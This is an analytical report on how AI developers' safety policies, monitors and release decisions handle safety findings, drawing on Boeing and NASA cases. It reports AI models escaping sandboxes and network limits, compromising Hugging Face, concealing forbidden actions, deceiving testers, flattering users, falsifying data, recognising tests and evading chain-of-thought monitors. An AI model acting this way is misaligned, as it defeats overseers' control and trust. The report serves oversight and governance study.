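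Some FAA staff knew about the change, but the group that decided what pilots had to learn did not, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that Boeing had not updated some certification documents and that information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

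Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the House report. Some of the FAA's authorized representatives at Boeing knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

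In 2016, one representative asked colleagues about repeated activation of MCAS and the effects of a faulty sensor, both of which were later factors in the crashes. The representative did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them. The committee saw "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement. Representatives have formal access to the regulator, but the company controls their pay and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure.

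The House committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). A second person relaying warnings inside the FAA would therefore have had the same problem as the engineers at Thiokol, whose managers overruled them.

The House Transportation Committee cited faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, as well as management's lack of openness and weak oversight, so overruled warnings explain only part of what happened with MCAS. Many engineers assumed that a pilot would recognize the problem and respond quickly. Because they shared this mistaken assumption, they had no warning to pass on, and Boeing also needed someone to test it.

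### Boeing after the crashes

Congress ordered an expert review of how Boeing and other manufacturers use delegated certification. The FAA's expert panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people, and published its report in February 2024. The panel found a gap at Boeing between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Many employees did not understand Boeing's several procedures for reporting concerns or were unsure which to use.

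Boeing had already changed how it managed the authorized representatives, and the panel thought this had reduced interference. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and furloughs. An AI company could create the same weakness if it gave a safety reviewer direct access to the board but let the executive whose launch she reviews decide her annual bonus.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the plane did not comply with the standards. If the allegation is correct, pressure on representatives continued after the reforms, although the regulator learned of this case, unlike the concerns of 2016.

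The FAA continued to delegate work to Boeing, renewing the company's authorization for three years in May 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing some final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX and 787 planes, a task the agency had taken over. Boeing and the FAA would issue these certificates in alternating weeks, so the FAA could compare the company's inspections with its own. A similar check would be useful to an AI developer that lets a product team run tests that a separate safety team used to run.

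### Warnings that worked

Accident investigators rarely study flights that were called off. Suppose engineers at each of two companies give 100 sound warnings, and managers heed 90 at the first company and 50 at the second. If three in ten ignored warnings lead to an accident, the first company has three accidents and the second has 15. Investigators would find an ignored warning behind every accident at both companies, but they could not tell from the accident files how often either company heeded warnings.

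A few successful warnings left public records. A shuttle returned in November 2008 with a piece broken off a valve in the system that kept its fuel tank pressurized. Engineers could not yet show that a similar fragment would be harmless on the next flight, so NASA postponed the launch several times for more tests and analysis. That flight took off safely in March 2009.

In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station but had thruster failures and helium leaks on the way. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely. NASA's engineers were less confident about the thrusters, and in August the agency decided to send the capsule back empty. The astronauts returned with SpaceX in March 2025, after about nine months in space on a mission planned for about eight days.

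The empty Starliner landed safely, but this doesn't prove that the warning was wrong. A safe landing would have been the most likely outcome even if the risk to the astronauts was too high. If the chance of a fatal failure had been one in 20, for example, the capsule would still have landed safely 95% of the time.

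## AI companies' written rules on who decides

AI companies have written rules for getting a safety finding to someone who can act on it. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, compares these rules in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, oversight inside and outside the company, and a procedure for changing the policy. METR describes several of these elements as "intentions," and in practice findings may reach executives by other routes.

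### Who writes, recommends and decides

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. Staff compile the reports that the group reads, but OpenAI does not name a team responsible for writing them.

For years, OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. On either account, different specialists lead each subject, so someone above them has to notice a danger that appears only when their results are combined, such as a model that is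 good at hacking and also hides what it does.

The advisers have considerable discretion over the evidence. They approve the threat models, which describe how a model could contribute to a disaster, so they help decide what staff test for. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a dangerous capability, but the advisers then make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence they have. This lets them discount a faulty test, but it would also let them discount an unwelcome result, as Merck's scientists did with VIGOR.

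OpenAI's framework does not set a quorum for its advisory group or provide for a deputy to the group's chair. European drug law, by contrast, requires a documented back-up for the qualified person. A missing chair would not hold up a release at OpenAI, because leadership can decide without the group's advice.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. If the framework covered the hypothetical coding model, the researcher could check the summary to see whether her 6% figure was still there after editing.

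Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its rules the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2, from October 2024, staff wrote a Capability Report and sent it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Before a release, they had to share the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Under version 3, experts take their findings to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision alone.

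It isn't obvious which arrangement is safer. Suppose the officer and the chief executive would each approve one in five unsafe models. If both had to approve, and they judged independently, they would let through one in 25. But an officer who knows what the chief executive wants may not judge independently, and then requiring both approvals adds little. An officer who decides alone can reach an unwelcome conclusion without having to persuade the person most responsible for revenue. The value of that freedom depends on who can replace the officer. The 2024 policy did not provide for a deputy, so if the officer had resigned, the chief executive would have been the only decider left.

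Google DeepMind relies on committees. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards, and alert thresholds that a model would reach first. Under the February 2025 version, when a model reaches an alert threshold, staff draw up a response plan, which corporate bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve. A model that has reached a critical level can go on general release only after the appropriate body finds its safety case adequate. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

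A committee can keep working after a member leaves, but the framework mentions several councils without specifying which one decides, so a researcher with an awkward result may not know whom she has to convince. Many Boeing employees had the same trouble with that company's procedures for reporting concerns.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the assessment | Staff, with no team named | Experts inside the company | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case |
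| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The same experts, through their findings | No separate advisory step |
| Decides | Chief executive or a designee | Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| Oversees | Board committee; the board can reverse decisions | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | AGI Safety Council reviews how the framework works |
| Deputy or quorum | Chief executive can designate someone; no quorum for the advisers | No deputy in the 2024 text | No quorum |

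### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of the company's ability to control them. It rolled this promise back in February 2026, when version 3 took effect, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would have less influence over how AI developed. Version 3 therefore separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

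The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Crossing the threshold would have obliged it to write a full argument about the risks of a model with misaligned goals. That extra work gave the people judging a close case a reason to decide that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

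Version 3 makes such reporting routine. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals. Researchers no longer have to get someone to declare that a threshold has been crossed before the company documents the risks.

The argument about competition has some merit, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival releases the same capability a month later. But the same argument would justify dropping almost any expensive safeguard that competitors lack. It is also strongest when the developer making it really is more careful than its competitors, and every developer tends to believe this about itself.

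The change also affects what a researcher can do with a bad result. Before, she could show that the model had crossed the threshold and that the safeguards weren't ready, and then point to the company's promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but someone now has to persuade it that it should.

### Rules that need no persuader

Some rules set what happens when a disagreement is unresolved. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of models with "Critical" capabilities, the more dangerous of its two levels, until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level.

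The rule became relevant in August 2026 with Astra, which later became OpenAI's first model with that designation. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, but continued smaller runs. Fortune (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns. The pause was still narrower than "halt further development" might suggest. The rule evidently helped, but people still decided how much to stop.

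OpenAI set a more specific rule the same month. Its monitoring system looks for models that gain unauthorized access, steal data, destroy things or try to defeat safeguards. When it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as its Sol model.

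The default matters because half an hour is often too short to establish whether an alert is real. Suppose the system sends 20 such alerts a month and one is real. If staff must pause any activity they can't clear in time, and they clear two-thirds of the 19 false alerts, they will pause about six harmless activities a month, along with the real violation. If they instead let activity continue unless they can confirm a violation within 30 minutes, and they manage this half the time, they will hardly ever pause anything needlessly, but a real violation will continue every other month.

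The rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, as Thiokol's managers were used to before the night of the Challenger teleconference, so a junior engineer on night duty doesn't have to be persuasive. Persuasion still matters earlier, when someone sets the monitor's sensitivity and decides which boundaries are critical. Researchers who lose six runs a month to false alarms will ask for a less sensitive monitor, and someone has to be able to refuse.

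A month later, on September 20, a model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours. If the alert was of the highest priority, the teams missed their own deadline by a wide margin. If it wasn't, OpenAI did not consider it critical for a model to reach the internet from an environment meant to keep it offline, which would be just as worrying.

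By November OpenAI had a central control system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It runs on the shared computing infrastructure, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into her own program. The models also stop if the control system fails. When the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and security staff get a call. This automates the step that took longest in September.

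OpenAI now requires a safety review of a model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to internal use, and again before general release. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated research environment, staff test its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records of work that employees did with Codex, the company's coding agent, to see how the new model tends to behave.

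This gives the researcher in the invented case a way to influence deployment that the Preparedness Framework did not. False success messages fall far below the framework's bar for severe harm, but a replay of real coding work could reveal them, and a failed test can keep the model away from employees. The test's effect depends largely on whether the company set the pass mark before it saw the score. If it did not, reviewers can always conclude that 6% is acceptable.

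In September 2026, OpenAI argued for extending the approach to training by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would give the training team a reason to seek out safety researchers, who otherwise have to approach the training team themselves. However, a team could easily meet the requirement with a poor document.

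### What the law requires

Since 2025, some of these rules have had legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI both require developers to describe how they manage the most serious risks. The Code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognized way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

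OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet these duties. Its bar for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also treats loss of control as a separate risk, with three tiers based on a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. A model reaches the second tier if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection. Alignment findings can therefore help determine a model's risk tier, whereas under the older framework they mainly served as evidence about safeguards. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory, so a finding may fit a tier without triggering any definite action.

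The laws first try to establish who is responsible. Under SB 53, a large developer must explain in its published framework how its internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework, and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to assign oversight, ownership of the risks, monitoring and internal assurance to particular people or bodies. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development, an arrangement much like NASA's independent technical authority. OpenAI divides legal responsibility by region, with one company answering for California's law and its Irish subsidiary for the EU Code. The subsidiary's directors oversee these risks for EU purposes, so a second board can ask questions about them.

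Developers also have to report incidents. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of reportable incident is almost by definition an alignment finding, because it involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, which excludes most laboratory results. Under the EU Code, the deadline for a first report ranges from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

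SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities or a manager with power to investigate about a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly, so a concern can reach the board without a named employee raising it there.

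SB 53's protection is narrow in two ways. First, it probably covers an alignment researcher but may not cover the product engineer she explained her results to, even though studies of laboratories suggest that such a person often passes a finding on. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees who report a breach of law. Second, a 6% rate of false success messages isn't a catastrophic danger, so a researcher who reported only that to the state would have little protection under SB 53. The EU Code covers any worker who gives the authorities information about serious risks from the company's models, and signatories must tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year.

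Anthropic has its own policy for staff who report breaches of its rules. In early 2026 it added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could matter because an engineer who is only half sure that a colleague has skipped a test is unlikely to file a formal accusation but might ask a question.

### Whether outsiders can check

A company that writes its own assessment can leave things out, as Merck did with three heart attacks, and others may not notice unless they see the data. Anthropic let METR see internal data for an assessment METR published on November 5, 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's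 August Risk Report had understated this acceleration.

Reviewers also need a clear standard to check against. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. This could mean either doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity, so two honest reviewers could have looked at the same data and disagreed about whether the company had crossed the threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in overall capabilities.

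Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It can also approve the choice of reviewers, so management can't pick a friendly one on its own. The trust needs to know when to request a review, and the same policy change requires Anthropic to brief it regularly. If the briefings come only from executives, the trustees will be in the same position as Merck's directors, who heard both the data and a reassuring explanation of it from the same man. Occasional meetings with the staff who ran the tests would help.

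OpenAI began an experiment in November 2026 by inviting Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to evaluate its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for on-site work in a secure environment, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, and cooling-off periods for assessors with possible conflicts of interest. Talking to employees is probably the most useful of these, because it can reveal objections that documents omit. A reviewer who had read only Thiokol's final recommendation to launch the space shuttle Challenger, for example, would not have learned that its engineers had objected.

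An AI audit can mean anything from an afternoon reviewing slides to months of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four assurance levels to show how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, which is roughly what the best outside reviewers do now. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

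Grades would help readers compare companies, but a developer could do only the minimum needed to earn a given grade. Accounting has the same problem when clients shop for a lenient auditor, so it matters who selects and pays the reviewers.

Some legislators want to make audits compulsory. CPO Magazine describes an Illinois bill that requires a yearly third-party audit of security safeguards and a report within 72 hours of a critical safety failure. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one to build up independent safety assessment and one on standards for AI auditors.

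### When companies rewrite their own rules

Critics object that all of this rests on promises a company can change, and cite OpenAI's April 2025 revision as an example. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer assess before release whether a model could manipulate people, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said it would do the latter only if it rigorously confirmed the rival's release, found that lowering its own safeguards did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the rival. OpenAI judges whether it has met the first two conditions.

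Anthropic has provided smaller examples. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time.

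Each change has a reasonable defense. A three-day delay probably did no harm, and a company that reports its own lapses is behaving better than one that hides them. The pattern is still uncomfortable, because a rule that companies relax whenever it becomes hard to follow has little effect. NASA's managers also had an explanation each time they waived the launch restriction for the shuttle's seals.

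Anthropic replies that nobody could have written good rules in 2023 for models that did not yet exist. It calls its policy a living document and publishes marked-up comparisons for most new versions, so outsiders can see what it has changed. Between September 2023 and May 2026 it put eight versions into effect, four of them in the last four months of that period. Not every revision loosened the rules. One of Anthropic's gave the trust its power over external reviews, and OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 made its monitoring considerably stricter. To judge whether the rules have weakened, someone therefore has to read each revision rather than count them.

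OpenAI also wants Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements, based on what models can do, that the company could not rewrite itself. Companies often support regulation in general but oppose specific bills, so OpenAI's position on particular bills will be better evidence of its support than this statement.

For now, the law mostly holds companies to their current published commitments. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Under the AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But a company can weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

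The companies' internal procedures don make the rules much harder to change. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and sends leadership a recommendation, as it does for a release. The company's lawyers run the process for changing the legal framework, and material updates go to the board committee and the Irish directors for oversight. People who want to release a model may therefore be able to relax a rule that blocks it, release the model the next day, and explain the change to the public almost a month later. A company could close this gap by letting stricter rules take effect at once but applying looser ones only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change.

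## AI releases that safety findings changed, delayed or failed to stop

Since 2025, AI companies have published enough about some releases to show how they handled safety findings. Most of these cases come from OpenAI, which has written several detailed accounts of its own mistakes.

### GPT-4o and the testers' doubts

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's review.

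OpenAI had run its usual tests of ability and behavior, then tried the update on a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, as they did before every launch, in what the company called "vibe checks." Some thought this version "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

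OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because a few people had misgivings about it. It released the update, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on a model. If that work had reached the launch team as a routine test, the testers would not have had to rely on a feeling.

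The good results were also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and the trial with users relied partly on the same ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, so the same bias affected both the training and the check on it.

It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and outsiders don't know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they usually had, their unease in April was weak evidence of a problem. Still, OpenAI could have asked them what felt off and written a few dozen test conversations to measure it, which might have taken a day or two.

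After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and similar behavior as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and users liked the model. Until then, it had used its tests for deception mostly to track progress.

### Claude Opus 4 and advice from outside

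Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception and hidden plans. Apollo found that this version often deceived people when doing so would help it reach a goal. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version to customers or its own staff.

Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card. Its own researchers had seen similar behavior and traced much of it to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic had accidentally left out some training examples meant to prevent this. After adding them, it concluded from its own tests that the problem was largely gone from the final model.

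Apollo's scenarios were extreme, and Apollo acknowledged that many of the model's schemes would probably have failed in practice. Apollo's advice was still unusually direct, and Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had tested.

Apollo's advice may not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and would probably have retrained the model anyway. Apollo's result may have made the work more urgent, or made it harder for anyone to argue that Anthropic's own researchers were exaggerating. Advice about an early version goes out of date as soon as the company changes the model, so a company that gets such advice should ask the same outsiders to test the version it plans to release.

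### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not make it generally available. The company gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix security flaws in important software.

Anthropic's staff had used the model first, and before giving them wide access to an early version, the company held a 24-hour alignment review for the first time. Researchers looked for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems, and the company did not withhold it after the review. According to the system card, the review missed the most serious behavior, which Anthropic discovered later. In rare cases, early versions acted recklessly to finish a task, or took actions they seemed to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic estimated that such concealment occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions.

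A day of testing is unlikely to reveal behavior that rare. If the reviewers ran 10,000 ordinary tasks and the behavior occurred once in 100,000, they would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it even once. Over a million tasks from employees, the behavior would be expected about ten times. Extending the review to a week would help a little, but choosing tasks more likely to lead the model to break rules would probably help more. The company also needs to keep monitoring the model after employees get access.

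Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the model was extremely good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and the company worried about what other people might do with it. Anthropic said the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its executives chose to hold the model back when the company's written rules did not require it. That was probably a good decision, but different executives could have made the opposite one under the same rules.

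In June, Anthropic released a safer version. Axios quoted Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, calling the release "deliberately more conservative."

### OpenAI's long-running model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when the company began using it internally, with limited access and monitoring.

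Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had instructed it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for posting them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the results on the website. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was given.

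OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures, but the company noticed them by monitoring the model and paused access. Nobody had to argue about whether a test was realistic, because the model had already done these things on the company's own systems. The pause also caused fairly little disruption, since few people were using the model and OpenAI had not promised it to customers.

Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions and added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

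One of those misses was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine, but it did no harm because it timed out. "Low severity" may be a fair description of the result, but a reviewer deciding whether to restore access should care more about what the model tried to do, because the next command might not time out.

By July 20, the model had been back in limited use for several weeks without a serious violation. The pause could not undo the effects of the earlier public post. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The information was harmless, but if the post had contained a password or a customer's data, withdrawing it would have come too late.

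### The Hugging Face incident and the Astra delay

Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a hacking test had escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running research-cluster jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Its monitoring had focused on internal use and its main training runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. The company had already learned from the long-running model that it needed to watch whole sequences of actions, but that lesson seems not to have reached the people running the hacking tests.

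On August 7, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model, which had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, might have critical hacking abilities. The company slowed Astra's development and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

OpenAI attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident and used the time to secure its training systems. The delay to Astra's release was mainly due to the model's hacking abilities, which triggered the strictest requirements of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28, after meeting the new requirements. It confirmed on September 1 that Astra had reached the critical level and released the model on September 3.

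Alignment findings probably played some part in the delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a newsletter that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." Axios took another of his remarks to mean that Astra showed signs of this too. Yet by September 1 OpenAI was calling Astra its most aligned model. Both statements could be true, since a model can be imperfect and still behave better than its predecessors, and OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training in the meantime. But together they make it hard to identify a particular alignment result that caused the delay.

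Staff departures may also have mattered. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, along with several other senior safety or ethics staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. If he was right, researchers influenced the decision partly because the company feared losing them, whatever their tests had found. Such influence is hard to see from outside, and it weakens once the most worried people have left.

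Anthropic decided not to pause work on its most capable models. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need one if it followed the safeguards described there.

### GPT-6 Astra, better behaved but harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares its test results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The rates in these results don't describe everyday use, because most of the tests were deliberately difficult and OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

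| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused unintended harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misbehavior flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Reasoning in those coding tasks showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

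The same system card warned that Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, revealed less about its misbehavior than Sol's did. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on this reasoning. Astra could also control its reasoning better and complete harder tasks without writing any. When researchers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI released Astra anyway. It wrote that it was confident in the release because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. OpenAI regards the model's good behavior as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It also pointed out that Astra had evaded the monitors largely in tests that pushed it to do so.

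A model that misbehaves less often isn't obviously better if monitors miss more of its misbehavior. For example, if Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol but monitors missed 40% of cases instead of 20%, the same number of cases would go unnoticed.

Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better also depends on the monitors, because OpenAI identified misbehavior in the replayed coding tasks by judging the models' reasoning. Sol received 73 flags and Astra received 34. If the monitor recognized Astra's serious misbehavior only half as often as Sol's, Astra would have received about 36 flags even if it had behaved as badly as Sol. Nobody has shown that the monitor was this much worse at catching Astra, but the possibility makes the comparison less reassuring.

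This objection doesn't apply to tests that scored what the model did, such as the one with the planted target, but Astra may have recognized that it was being tested. For the coding tasks, OpenAI checked this by excluding every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This check reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

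The UK AI Security Institute, one of two outside organizations that also examined Astra, placed it in simulated hacking exercises. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

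Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was allowed to think. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence in either direction.

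Apollo could give Anthropic firm advice about an early version of Claude Opus 4 because that model misbehaved openly. If a model behaves well but seems to know it is being tested, an honest adviser may be unable to make a firm recommendation. A company that delays a launch only if there is a clear objection will then release the model, even though nobody has shown that it is safe.

OpenAI attached conditions to Astra's release. It extended its monitoring to all outside use of the model with tools, and it initially limited access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also said it had no current plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off. It warned that if future models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehavior.

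On September 9, six days after the launch, OpenAI expanded the system card's account of its limitations. The revised text made clear that finding no failures in these tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere.

### A second pause and the end of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training again after a research model got past its network restrictions on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause directly to this incident. OpenAI said the pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted until October 1.

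The training pause did not cover releases. OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, around September 22. On September 29 it published safety information for "dots," always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Customers may hardly notice a pause that covers only training.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

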